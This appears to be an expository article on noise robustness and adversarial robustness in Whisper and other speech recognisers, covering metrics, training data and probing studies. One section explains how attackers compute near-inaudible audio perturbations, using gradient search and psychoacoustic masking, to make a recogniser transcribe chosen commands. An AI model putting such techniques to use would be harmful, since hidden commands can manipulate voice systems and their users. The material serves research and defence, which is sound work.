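# Natural-noise robustness and adversarial robustness in Whisper-style speech recognition

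## How speech recognisers work and how their errors under noise are measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text, and a model that does this is called a recogniser. Whisper, a family of recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022, copes well with poor recordings. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) mixed the chatter of a crowded pub into test clips, and Whisper made fewer errors than the 14 other models they compared once the chatter was loud. But in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) misled Whisper by adding barely audible sound that they had computed to make the model fail.

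### How a clip becomes text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each representing the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. Whisper uses 16,000 of these samples per second and processes 30 seconds at a time, so each segment has 480,000 numbers. It first converts them into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. To do this, it measures the strength of the sound in 80 bands over a 25-millisecond window, takes the logarithm, then moves the window 10 milliseconds along and repeats. The bands follow the Mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, so they get wider as frequency rises. The grid for a 30-second segment has 3,000 columns of 80 values.

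An encoder then processes the grid. Two convolution layers, which slide small filters along the time axis, halve the number of columns, so each remaining column represents 20 milliseconds. The columns then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, the same kind of layer that large language models use, in which every column can draw on information from every other. The smallest Whisper model has four blocks in its encoder and 39 million parameters in total; the largest has 32 blocks and 1.55 billion parameters.

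The decoder, a second transformer stack of the same depth, produces the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. A few control tokens before the words mark the start of the transcript and specify the language (one of 99), whether to transcribe or translate, and whether to add timestamps. A separate token marks a segment without speech. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the encoder's output and all the preceding tokens, so one wrong word can lead to errors in later ones.

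Every step from the waveform to these probabilities is differentiable, so anyone with the model's weights can calculate how a tiny change to each of the 480,000 samples would change the probability of a given transcript. Attackers adjust the audio using the same calculus that training uses to adjust the weights.

Some recognisers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) instead of a decoder that writes token by token. For each short frame of audio, a CTC model assigns a probability to every letter and to a special blank. A fixed rule then merges the frame labels by deleting adjacent repeats and then blanks. For example, the labels a, a, b, blank, blank, b reduce to "abb" (Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Audio Adversarial Examples*). The blanks between the two b's keep them from being merged into one. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern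 Era* that a CTC model predicts each frame's label independently of the labels around it, so it learns little about which words tend to follow which and often needs a separate language model to do well. An encoder-decoder such as Whisper learns these word patterns in training.

In self-supervised pretraining, a model such as wav2vec 2.0 first learns from thousands of hours of speech without transcripts. Training hides parts of the model's internal representation of the audio, and the model learns to pick the right content for each gap from among distractors. It then learns to transcribe, sometimes from very little labelled speech. Whisper skips this stage and learns directly from web audio paired with whatever transcripts came with it.

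### Counting errors and measuring noise

Word error rate (WER) is the standard score for a transcript. It counts the word edits that separate the recogniser's output from the correct text:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number missing, $I$ the number inserted and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. If a recogniser transcribes the ten-word sentence "please turn off the kitchen light before you go out" as "please turn of the kitchen lights before go out now", it has substituted two words ("of", "lights"), dropped one ("you") and inserted one ("now"), so the WER is 4/10, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100%. A fourteen-word output that shared no words with the original would count as ten substitutions and four insertions, for a WER of 140%.

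WER counts every word error equally, so a harmless "to" for "two" adds as much as "except" for "accept". It also counts differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues therefore standardised the text before calculating WER, which lowered it by up to half on several datasets, usually because of a quirk such as reference transcripts that split contractions in two. They warn that standardisation rules developed by inspecting Whisper's output could favour Whisper.

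A recogniser with a low WER can also make mistakes in many sentences. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) ran the Lingvo recogniser on 1,000 clean clips. Its WER was 4.47%, but it got only 58.6% of the sentences entirely right.

For the noise itself the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. If $x$ is the speech and $\delta$ the added sound,

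$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert \delta\rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, a measure of overall amplitude. At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal amplitude. At 20 dB the speech has ten times the amplitude of the noise, and at 40 dB a hundred times. Higher numbers thus mean fainter noise. The pub noise that gave Whisper its advantage was at SNRs below 10 dB, where the chatter has about a third of the amplitude of the speech or more. Olivier and Raj mostly worked at 35 to 40 dB.

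### Three properties called robustness

Olivier and Raj point out that "robustness" has at least three meanings in speech recognition. A model is robust to distribution shift if it still works on data unlike its training data, such as new accents, microphones or subjects of conversation. It is robust to random or ambient noise if hiss, traffic or chatter causes few errors. It is adversarially robust if errors stay low even when someone has computed the added sound to cause them. Here, natural-noise robustness includes robustness to both accents and chatter, since nobody designed either to cause errors.

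The difference between random and adversarial noise has a simple mathematical form. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on audio $x$ with correct transcript $y$. The loss is high when the model gives the correct transcript a low probability, and unlike WER, which jumps by whole words, it changes smoothly with the audio. For noise drawn at random from some distribution $\mathcal{N}$, the quantity of interest is an average:

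$$R_{\text{random}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$$

For adversarial noise it is a maximum over every perturbation up to some size $\varepsilon$:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The maximum comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a paper on images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made the same distinction between average-case and worst-case performance for image classifiers. They also wrote that speech research had concentrated on common noise because street sounds and background chatter are widespread and remained an unsolved problem.

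If 999 out of 1,000 faint hisses leave a transcript intact and one ruins it, the average loss hardly changes, but the maximum is the loss on the ruined transcript. A test with random noise would almost always miss that hiss, whereas an attacker would search for it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, develops a standard between the average and the worst case. It requires low loss on all but a small proportion of the allowed perturbations, and it approaches the worst case as that proportion shrinks towards zero.

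In the formula, the maximum is inside the average over clips, so the attacker can compute a different perturbation for each recording. If the maximum were outside the average, the attacker would have to find one sound that works on every recording, called a universal perturbation, which is harder.

Natural-noise and adversarial tests also usually use very different noise levels. Pub chatter at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB has about thirty times the amplitude of an adversarial perturbation at 40 dB. The natural-noise test measures average error over loud sounds, while the adversarial test measures error under the most harmful perturbation found among very quiet ones, so a good score on one test does not imply a good score on the other.

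### How an attacker finds the perturbation

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through the model. OpenAI published Whisper's weights, so anyone can mount one. A black-box attacker can only submit audio and look at the output.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong transcript, even gibberish, while a targeted attack must produce a sentence the attacker chose, such as Olivier and Raj's "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Targeted attacks are much harder, and researchers usually count one as successful only if the output matches the target exactly. Several early attacks on speech models were untargeted. Such attacks can matter when they corrupt most of the words, as they can with Whisper, but Carlini and Wagner dismissed them because getting "sentense" for "sentence" does an attacker little good.

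Nobody can check every perturbation of a given size, so researchers approximate the maximum. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a small or zero perturbation, it repeats the update

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ shows whether raising or lowering each audio sample would increase the loss. The update moves every sample by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it. If the perturbation then exceeds the size limit, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings it back within the limit. When the limit applies to each sample separately, projection clips the perturbation at each sample to $\pm\varepsilon$. When it applies to overall amplitude, projection scales the whole perturbation down, and the step usually follows the gradient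 itself instead of its signs. An SNR of 40 dB corresponds to an overall limit of $\varepsilon = \lVert x\rVert_2/100$. A targeted attack lowers the loss on the chosen sentence instead of raising the loss on the correct one.

Olivier and Raj ran 200 such steps per clip, which took about two minutes on a single graphics processor for the medium-sized Whisper model.

PGD can prove that a model is vulnerable by finding one harmful perturbation, but it cannot prove that a model is safe, because the search may have missed a worse one. Mądry and colleagues tested how likely this is by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not find much worse perturbations. Their evidence comes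 from small image classifiers, so it is a reason to take PGD seriously for speech but does not guarantee that the search will find the worst perturbations there.

### Where audio attacks came from, and what decibels miss

Researchers attacked image classifiers before they attacked speech recognisers. Before 2018, attackers who wanted a speech recogniser to output a chosen command mostly had to synthesise new, noise-like audio. The best method for altering existing speech could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini and Wagner showed that altered speech could be transcribed as a chosen phrase that need not sound like the original. They attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a CTC model, using 100 clips with ten randomly chosen wrong sentences for each, and succeeded every time. The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the speech, which they compared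 to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

For that figure, Carlini and Wagner compared the loudest single sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech, so it is not an SNR with the sign reversed. Speech has high peaks and long quiet stretches, so a perturbation that stays at its maximum allowed amplitude throughout the clip looks fainter on their scale than it would as an SNR. They acknowledged that the measure might be imperfect but expected a small enough perturbation to be inaudible anyway.

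Listeners heard many of these perturbations. Qin and colleagues played single clips to people recruited online and asked whether they heard any background noise. They said yes for 19% of clean clips and 66% of clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method. Qin and colleagues then built perturbations around frequency masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. MP3 compression uses the same effect to discard data. Their attack keeps the perturbation below the speech's masking threshold at each moment and frequency, even where that allows more total energy. Listeners reported noise in 23% of these clips, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that for clean audio. When they could also hear the original, they picked the clean version as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The audibility of a perturbation therefore depends partly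 on whether listeners have something to compare it with.

SNR can misrank two perturbations by how audible they are. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) varied how strictly human hearing thresholds constrained their attack. The strictest setting had an SNR of 19.4 dB and a looser one 21.8 dB, so by SNR the strict version was noisier. By their own measure, which counts only the energy above the hearing threshold, the strict version had less audible noise.

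A perturbation can also pass the usual decibel test and still be easy to hear. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, made perturbations for one-second voice commands that averaged below −40 dB on Carlini and Wagner's scale for every spoken command, well within what earlier work had accepted. Eighteen people heard a clean clip and a perturbed one, followed by a repeat of one of the two, and had to say which was repeated. They were right in 97% of trials when the original speech was quiet, 92% when it was of medium loudness and 56%, close to guessing, when it was loud. Much of the audible difference came before and after the spoken word, where no speech covered the added sound. The sample was small, and these were universal perturbations, which have to be stronger than ones made for a single clip. Even so, a single decibel figure for a whole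 clip clearly leaves out much of what determines whether listeners notice a perturbation.

No agreed measure has replaced the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for judging whether listeners will notice an adversarial perturbation. In *How to fool audio models for AI*, from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo describes the problem as open and thinks different kinds of audio will probably need different measures. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes another approach, in which researchers collected 200 volunteers' judgements of perturbed music as a basis for a learned model of what sounds similar. Most attacks on speech recognisers are still reported with an SNR, which is a good measure of how much energy the attacker added but only a rough guide to whether anyone would notice.

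## How Whisper was trained and how much natural robustness it gained

Whisper's natural-noise robustness comes mostly from its training data. Radford and colleagues chose a standard transformer so that they could attribute the results to the data rather than to a better architecture.

At the time, academic datasets with carefully checked transcripts were small. A typical one had about 1,000 hours of audio, and SpeechStew, which combined seven of them, had only 5,140. Audio without transcripts was far more plentiful, and researchers had trained self-supervised models on as much as a million hours of it, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a transcribed dataset. Radford and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning made recognisers brittle, because a model can lower its error rate on a dataset by learning that dataset's quirks. They cited an image model whose accuracy on ImageNet, a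 large photo dataset, rose by 9.2% after fine-tuning, while its average accuracy on seven other photo datasets did not improve.

Whisper was trained on web audio with plentiful transcripts that nobody had checked one by one. Researchers call training on such imperfect, ready-made labels weak supervision.

### Turning web captions into training data

Radford and colleagues collected transcribed audio from the internet, covering many speakers, languages, rooms and microphones. They wanted variety in the audio but saw no similar benefit in variable transcript quality, so most of their filtering dealt with the transcripts.

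Many online transcripts come from other speech recognisers, and a model trained on them learns to reproduce those systems' quirks. Older systems often left out capitals, commas, question marks or paragraph breaks. Radford and colleagues therefore discarded transcripts that showed signs of being machine-generated, such as text entirely in capitals or lower case.

They then checked that the speech and the transcript were in the same language, using one detector for the audio and another for the text. If the languages didn't match, they dropped the pair, unless the transcript was in English, in which case they kept it as an example of translation into English. This rule sometimes let in mislabelled data. The dataset supposedly had 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, but most of it was English speech that the audio detector had labelled as Welsh, paired with English captions.

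After removing near-duplicate transcripts, OpenAI cut the audio into 30-second segments and matched each with the words spoken in it. They kept about a tenth of the segments that contained no speech, so that the model would learn to recognise when nobody is talking. They then trained a first model and inspected by hand the large data sources on which it made many errors. They found partial transcripts, text misaligned with the audio, and machine-generated captions that the earlier filters had missed.

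The resulting dataset had 680,000 hours of audio, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English, 125,000 hours of translation examples, and about 438,000 hours of English speech with English text. Many of the remaining web captions included speakers' names, so early models tended to output made-up names for the people speaking. Radford and colleagues had to fine-tune the models briefly on transcripts without names to stop this.

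Speech researchers often use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the audio. Radford and colleagues trained the original Whisper models without it and relied on the dataset's diversity for robustness. They made only two or three passes through the dataset, so there was little risk of the models memorising it. For large-v2, an improved version of the largest model, they trained for 2.5 times as many passes and added SpecAugment, which hides random frequency bands and stretches of time in the spectrogram. They also added two methods that reduce overfitting by randomly skipping layers and varying how words are split into tokens.

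SpecAugment explains very little of the largest model's published results, most of which come from large-v2, the version trained with it. Across the 13 English datasets other than LibriSpeech's clean test set, the original large model, trained without SpecAugment, averages a WER of 12.9%, and large-v2 averages 12.8%.

### Robustness to unfamiliar recordings

A model with a low error rate on one dataset usually has a fairly low error rate on others too. Effective robustness, a measure that Radford and colleagues took from research on image classifiers, is the improvement beyond what this pattern predicts. Researchers plot ordinary models' errors on a reference dataset against their errors on unfamiliar datasets and fit a curve $\beta$. For a model $f$, the effective robustness is then

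$$\rho(f) = \beta\big(\mathrm{WER}_{\text{reference}}(f)\big) - \mathrm{WER}_{\text{unfamiliar}}(f)$$

A positive value means that the model makes fewer errors on unfamiliar recordings than its reference score predicts.

The reference dataset is LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that most academic recognisers are trained on. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper zero-shot, without training it on any of the test datasets' training data. They compared large-v2 with a large wav2vec 2.0 model, the LibriSpeech-trained model with the closest score on LibriSpeech's clean test set. Both have a WER of 2.7% on that set, so any difference on other datasets is a difference in effective robustness.

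| Dataset | Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 WER (%) | Whisper large-v2 WER (%) | Reduction in errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | Clear audiobook readings | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| LibriSpeech other | Harder audiobook readings | 6.2 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Common Voice | Volunteers reading sentences, many accents | 29.9 | 9.0 | 69.9 |
| CORAAL | Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6 | 16.2 | 54.5 |
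| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 28.3 | 13.8 | 51.2 |
| AMI, headset | Meetings, a microphone on each speaker | 37.0 | 16.9 | 54.3 |
| AMI, distant | Meetings, one microphone further away | 67.6 | 36.4 | 46.2 |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties, microphones worn by guests | 65.8 | 25.5 | 61.2 |
| Average of all 13 datasets except LibriSpeech clean | | 29.3 | 12.8 | 55.2 |

The two models have almost the same error rate on the harder audiobooks, which resemble wav2vec 2.0's training data, but Whisper makes far fewer errors on nearly everything else. Whisper still gets more than a third of the words wrong in meetings recorded with a distant microphone, over twice its error rate with headsets. Proportionally, that is a bigger increase than wav2vec 2.0's, though Whisper starts from a much lower error rate.

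The two models differ in more than their data, since the wav2vec 2.0 model ran without a language model and Whisper's decoder acts as one. Radford and colleagues suspect that the decoder accounts for part of the robustness, but say it is unclear how much comes from the encoder and how much from the decoder. The gap also depends on which wav2vec 2.0 model is used. Another one, from a project on domain shift in self-supervised pretraining, has a word error rate of 2.6% on LibriSpeech clean and averages 23.7% on the other 13 datasets. Whisper's average is 46% lower than that, which is still a large gap, but smaller than in the published comparison.

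Whisper compares less favorably with two NVIDIA models trained on a mixture of existing speech datasets that included LibriSpeech. One of them averages a 12.0% word error rate on the same 13 datasets, slightly better than Whisper large-v2. That model may have been trained on data from some of these datasets, and Whisper does better on CHiME-6 (25.5% against 30.5%) and on meetings recorded with a distant microphone (36.4% against 39.9%). Whisper also beats it on all seven sets of long recordings that Radford and colleagues tried. Even so, training on a mixture of varied, well-transcribed datasets can evidently achieve much of what web audio did for Whisper on short clips.

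Radford and colleagues also compared Whisper with people. By 2022 the best recognisers had a WER of 1.4% on LibriSpeech clean, far below an earlier estimate of 5.8% for humans. But models trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a human on other datasets. Radford and colleagues argue that the LibriSpeech comparison was unfair because the models, unlike the human, had trained on similar recordings. The best Whisper models roughly matched the accuracy and robustness of the one person tested. In a separate test on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, professional transcribers had a WER only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's.

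Whisper's remaining mistakes are often unlike a person's. Larger Whisper models confuse similar-sounding words less often, but they can still repeat a phrase in a loop, skip the first or last words of a segment, or produce a transcript unrelated to the audio.

### Robustness to added noise

Datasets differ in accents, rooms and microphones all at once, so Radford and colleagues isolated the effect of background noise by adding it to the LibriSpeech clean test clips. They used either white noise, a steady hiss with equal energy at all frequencies, or recorded pub noise. They scaled the noise to each clip to reach a chosen SNR, and tested Whisper and 14 other models at a range of SNRs. Twelve of the other models had been trained on LibriSpeech in pretraining, fine-tuning or both, and the remaining two were the NVIDIA models.

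At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 40 dB, many of the other models made fewer errors than Whisper. This is unsurprising, because the audio at that level is nearly clean and the clips come from LibriSpeech, the dataset those models were trained on. Every model got worse as the noise grew louder, but Whisper lost accuracy more slowly than those models. With pub noise at an SNR below 10 dB, Whisper made fewer errors than all 14 other models.

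The NVIDIA models, which were trained on mixed data, did best in light noise and lost to Whisper only in heavy noise. The next best model in light noise was fine-tuned only on LibriSpeech, and its errors rose faster than the NVIDIA models' did as the noise increased. This fits the idea that varied training data helps with noise, although the models also differ in architecture and size. Radford and colleagues considered Whisper's advantage most evident with pub noise, which is closer than synthetic hiss to the background of ordinary recordings.

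The test uses only two noises and one style of speech. Mixing noise into clean clips also leaves out room echo and the way people raise their voices over a crowd. Speech Robust Bench, a later benchmark, covers many more kinds of distortion. The noise in this test was random, so the results don't measure robustness to adversarial perturbations.

### How much the number of hours mattered

To test the effect of dataset size, Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized Whisper models on 0.5% to 8% of the dataset and compared them with one trained on all of it. They trained on the smaller sets until the model stopped improving on held-out data. The English scores are averages over 12 datasets.

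| Hours of training audio | English WER (%) | Multilingual WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 | 72.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 | 45.0 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

The first doubling of the data cut English errors by 36%, and the fourth cut them by 11%. The last step multiplied the data by 12.5, or about 3.6 doublings, but cut errors by only 9%, less than 3% per doubling. A model trained on 54,486 hours had an error rate within one percentage point of that of a model trained on the whole dataset.

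Radford and colleagues offer three explanations. English recognition may be approaching human accuracy, which leaves few errors to remove. The models may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from so much audio. Or adding more data may no longer help much. They say their results don't show which of the last two explanations is right.

Other languages had more to gain. When Radford and colleagues compared languages by how many hours of training audio each had, error rates halved for every sixteenfold increase:

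$$\mathrm{WER} \propto h^{-1/4}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hours of training data in that language. Each doubling of $h$ removes about 16% of the errors. On a logarithmic scale, the number of hours accounted for 83% of the variation in error rate between languages. Most languages had less than 1,000 hours, so they were still on the steep part of the curve.

The experiment changed the quantity of audio much more than its variety, because even a few per cent of a huge web collection contains thousands of hours from all sorts of speakers, rooms and microphones. Variety could still be very important even though the English curve flattens, if some tens of thousands of hours are enough to cover most of it. Testing that directly would require comparing different kinds of data, and OpenAI did not release Whisper's training set.

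### An open replication

In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) built a public substitute for Whisper's training data and trained models with Whisper's architecture on it. They filtered 3 million hours of English audio from the internet down to 1 million.

In their experiments, filtering out poor transcripts lowered the WER even though it left less training data. The smallest model had a WER of 37.2%, averaged over 14 datasets, when trained on 2 million hours filtered only by language. They then removed every transcript in which a line exactly repeated the one before, a common fault of machine-made captions. This discarded 40% of the audio, but the WER fell to 22.7%. Another filter compared each uploaded transcript with a machine-generated one for the same audio and dropped the audio if the two differed too much. Used alone, this filter left 0.9 million hours and lowered the WER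 to 20.7%, which is 44% fewer errors than with the full 2 million hours.

The full-sized models came close to Whisper. The best large one, trained on 680,000 hours of English, averages 12.6% on the 14 datasets, compared with 12.2% for the original Whisper large. It scores 2.7% on LibriSpeech clean, the same as both models in the matched pair. To measure effective robustness, Ngo and colleagues used five datasets: Common Voice, CORAAL, CHiME-6 and the two versions of AMI. Their model averages 22.7% on these, compared with 20.8% for Whisper large-v2 and 47.2% for wav2vec 2.0. So a separate team, using its own web data, reproduced most of the gap between Whisper and wav2vec 2.0.

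They also compared kinds of training data, which the matched pair could not do. They trained the same 244-million-parameter model either on their web audio or on 113,000 hours of English from academic datasets, processing the same total amount of audio in each case. On most of the short-clip tests, models trained on the two kinds of data performed fairly similarly, partly because the academic mixture included training material from several of the test datasets. CORAAL and CHiME-6 were not in that mixture, and there the web-trained models made fewer errors and had positive effective robustness. Since the architecture was identical, the difference must come from the data. This is better evidence for the value of varied web audio than the comparison with wav2vec 2.0, though it rests on only two unfamiliar datasets.

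Training on web audio does not guarantee this result. Ngo and colleagues also trained models on the English part of YODAS, a YouTube collection that mixes human and automatic captions. Those models did worse at every size they tried, by up to 2.7 percentage points.

Increasing the training data from about 50,000 hours to 1 million, while keeping the total amount of audio processed constant, also brought small gains. The WER of a 74-million-parameter model fell by 2.1 points on short clips and 0.6 points on long recordings. A model this small may not have been able to make use of more data.

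### What later recognisers trained on

OpenAI changed both the amount and the kind of training data between large-v2, which its *Model card* dates to December 2022, and large-v3, released in November 2023. According to the *Whisper large-v3* model card, the newer model was trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. Four-fifths of the audio therefore had machine-made transcripts, a kind of transcript the original project had worked hard to remove. This time, however, OpenAI chose the model that produced them, and large-v2's transcripts include punctuation and capitals. Large-v3 also divides the spectrogram into 128 frequency bands instead of 80.

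OpenAI reports 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. The English gains are uneven. In the scores that Ngo and colleagues list, using about seven times as much audio lowered the WER on the clear audiobooks of LibriSpeech clean from 2.7% to 2.0%, but left the average over their five difficult, unfamiliar datasets at 20.8%. WER fell from 36.4% to 34.2% on distant-microphone meetings, but rose from 16.2% to 18.7% on CORAAL and from 25.5% to 26.8% on CHiME-6.

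OpenAI made large-v3-turbo, released in autumn 2024, by cutting large-v3's decoder from 32 layers to 4 and training the smaller model further. According to the release note, quoted in *Whisper large-v3-turbo* (Wu, 2024), this training consisted of two more passes over large-v3's transcription data, without the translation examples. OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* model card gives the total as more than 5 million hours of "labeled data", which must include the transcripts that large-v2 generated. The turbo model averages 21.4% on the same five datasets, only slightly worse than large-v3. Whisper can evidently keep most of its natural robustness without a deep decoder, although some of the turbo model's robustness may come from training with the larger decoder before the cut.

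Training sets have kept growing. The *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) states that the model, which connects an audio encoder to a large language model, was trained on 13 million hours of audio and a large amount of text. That is 19 times as much audio as the original Whisper had. Researchers outside the large companies also have more data available. *YODAS v3* (2026), the successor to the YouTube collection that Ngo and colleagues tested, has over 1 million hours.

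Some developers now select difficult audio instead of relying on the web to supply it. SpaceXAI trained its transcription model on live, noisy, multilingual recordings from a range of environments, according to its *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026). *ParaASR* (2026) fine-tuned its model on about 100,000 hours of short clips, including distant speech and very noisy scenes, and had people check the transcripts of the proprietary recordings. For longer recordings, it used three existing recognisers to produce candidate transcripts. It also paired clips that had no speech or very heavy noise with an empty transcript, so that the model would learn to write nothing when it cannot make out any words.

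## How Whisper handles background sound inside the network

Whisper retains detailed information about background sound even in the last layer of its encoder, although its errors rise more slowly than other recognisers' as the noise gets louder. Researchers had usually expected a robust recogniser to discard noise early, so that its deeper layers would compute nearly the same numbers, called noise-invariant representations, for a noisy recording as for a clean one.

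### Training a recogniser to ignore noise

Liang, Huang and Lipton (2018), in *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition*, built the usual expectation into the training itself. They made a noisy copy $x'$ of each training clip $x$ and minimised

$$L = L_c(x) + \alpha L_c(x') + \gamma\,\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert^2 - \lambda \cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

Here $L_c$ is the ordinary transcription loss, $\phi$ is the encoder's output, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The third term penalises the distance between the clean and noisy representations. A model could reduce that distance just by shrinking all its representations, so the last term rewards clean and noisy representations that point in the same direction.

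In noise at an SNR of 6 dB, a model trained only on clean speech got 27.8% of characters wrong. Adding noisy copies to the training data cut this to 10.8%, and adding the penalty cut it further to 6.0%. Liang and colleagues used only 960 hours of speech, so their data had far less natural variety than OpenAI's.

### Probing Whisper's layers

OpenAI used no such penalty. To find out what Whisper had learned instead, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *Whisper-AT*, used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the outputs of a network's layers. They kept the weights of the large Whisper model's encoder fixed and fed it clips from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings of 50 kinds of environmental sound, such as church bells, sheep and breaking glass. For each of the encoder's 32 layers, they trained a separate probe to name the sound from that layer's output.

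A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each possible answer and picks the highest. Because it does so little processing, it can identify the sounds accurately only if the layer already contains that information in an accessible form. If Whisper had discarded the background sound, accuracy in the deep layers would have fallen towards 2%, the rate expected from guessing among 50 sounds.

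Gong and colleagues ran the same test on other recognisers, including the self-supervised model HuBERT and a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained for robustness. In all of these, accuracy fell in the deeper layers, as is usually expected. Whisper's deepest layers still had the information, and a linear classifier using only the last layer's output named 87.0% of the sounds correctly. A classifier combining all the layers reached 90.2% for Whisper, 82.2% for the largest HuBERT and 78.5% for wav2vec 2.0. The other models had also kept a good deal of information about the sounds, but mostly in their earlier layers.

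Gong and colleagues concluded that Whisper encodes the type of background sound and then transcribes the speech in a way that depends on it, which they call noise-conditioned recognition. Some earlier recognisers received information about the noise as an extra input, but Whisper learned to extract this information from the audio, with only transcripts as labels.

### Which sounds Whisper can transcribe over

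If Whisper uses its information about a background sound to transcribe speech over it, its transcription should be most robust to the sounds it represents most clearly. To test this, Gong and colleagues mixed each of the 50 sounds into speech and measured how much the WER rose as the SNR fell from 20 dB to −10 dB, where the sound has about three times the amplitude of the speech. They compared this rise with how reliably the last-layer probe identified the same sound played alone.

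Sounds that the probe identified well tended to degrade Whisper's transcription less. Whisper was rarely robust to sounds that the probe identified poorly, but it also failed on some that the probe identified well. Gong and colleagues think these sounds overlap so heavily with speech that no recogniser could handle them. They therefore describe being able to recognise a sound as necessary but not sufficient for robustness to it.

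A correlation across 50 sounds in one model is limited evidence that Whisper must identify a background sound to transcribe speech over it. The correlation could have a common cause. For example, a sound whose frequencies are very different from those of speech is easy both to name and to transcribe over, even if the decoder never uses information about what the sound is. Larger Whisper models are better at transcribing noisy speech and provide better information for naming sounds, but they might improve at both for unrelated reasons.

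The probe shows that a recogniser can be robust to noise without a noise-invariant representation, which is Gong and colleagues' main claim. They still recommend training for invariance when data is scarce.

### Whether Whisper uses what it encodes

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. In Whisper large-v3, this may be true of information about whether a clip contains speech. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman et al., 2025) used 400 clips with speech and 400 without, concentrating on cases where the model had transcribed non-speech sounds as coherent words. Linear probes on decoder layers 10 to 28 distinguished the two groups perfectly, even though the model had written words for both. The probes may have partly picked up on the kind of text Whisper invents, since they used the decoder's state at the end of the transcript.

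Glazer and colleagues also trained probes to tell "clean" LibriSpeech recordings from "other" ones. Accuracy rose from 58.4% at the start of the encoder to 90.0% at layer 27. This is weak evidence that Whisper keeps information about noise because, as Liang and colleagues explain, LibriSpeech's creators assigned speakers to these groups according to how many errors an earlier recogniser made on them. The probe may have detected accents or unclear speech instead of noise.

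Whisper's encoder keeps information about background noise even while someone is talking. The Whisper-AT probe didn't test this, because it used sounds without any speech. In *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR*, Gopal, Anshul and colleagues (2025) trained small modules to split the output of a frozen Whisper encoder into a speech part and a remainder. A classifier given the remainder identified which of ten background noises was playing behind the speech 98% of the time.

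Their modules also cut the WER on noisy recordings from 13.7% to 2.5%. Most of this improvement must have come from adapting to the dataset rather than removing noise, because unmodified Whisper had a WER of 12.8% even on the clean versions of the same recordings.

Changing a network's activations and observing the effect on its output gives better evidence about what the network uses. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) did this in *AudioSAE* with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Some features respond to recognisable sounds such as laughter or environmental noise. Aparin and colleagues found features that predicted when Whisper would mistake a clip without speech for speech, then shifted them in the opposite direction while the model ran. This reduced false detections by 70% and hardly raised the WER on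 real speech.

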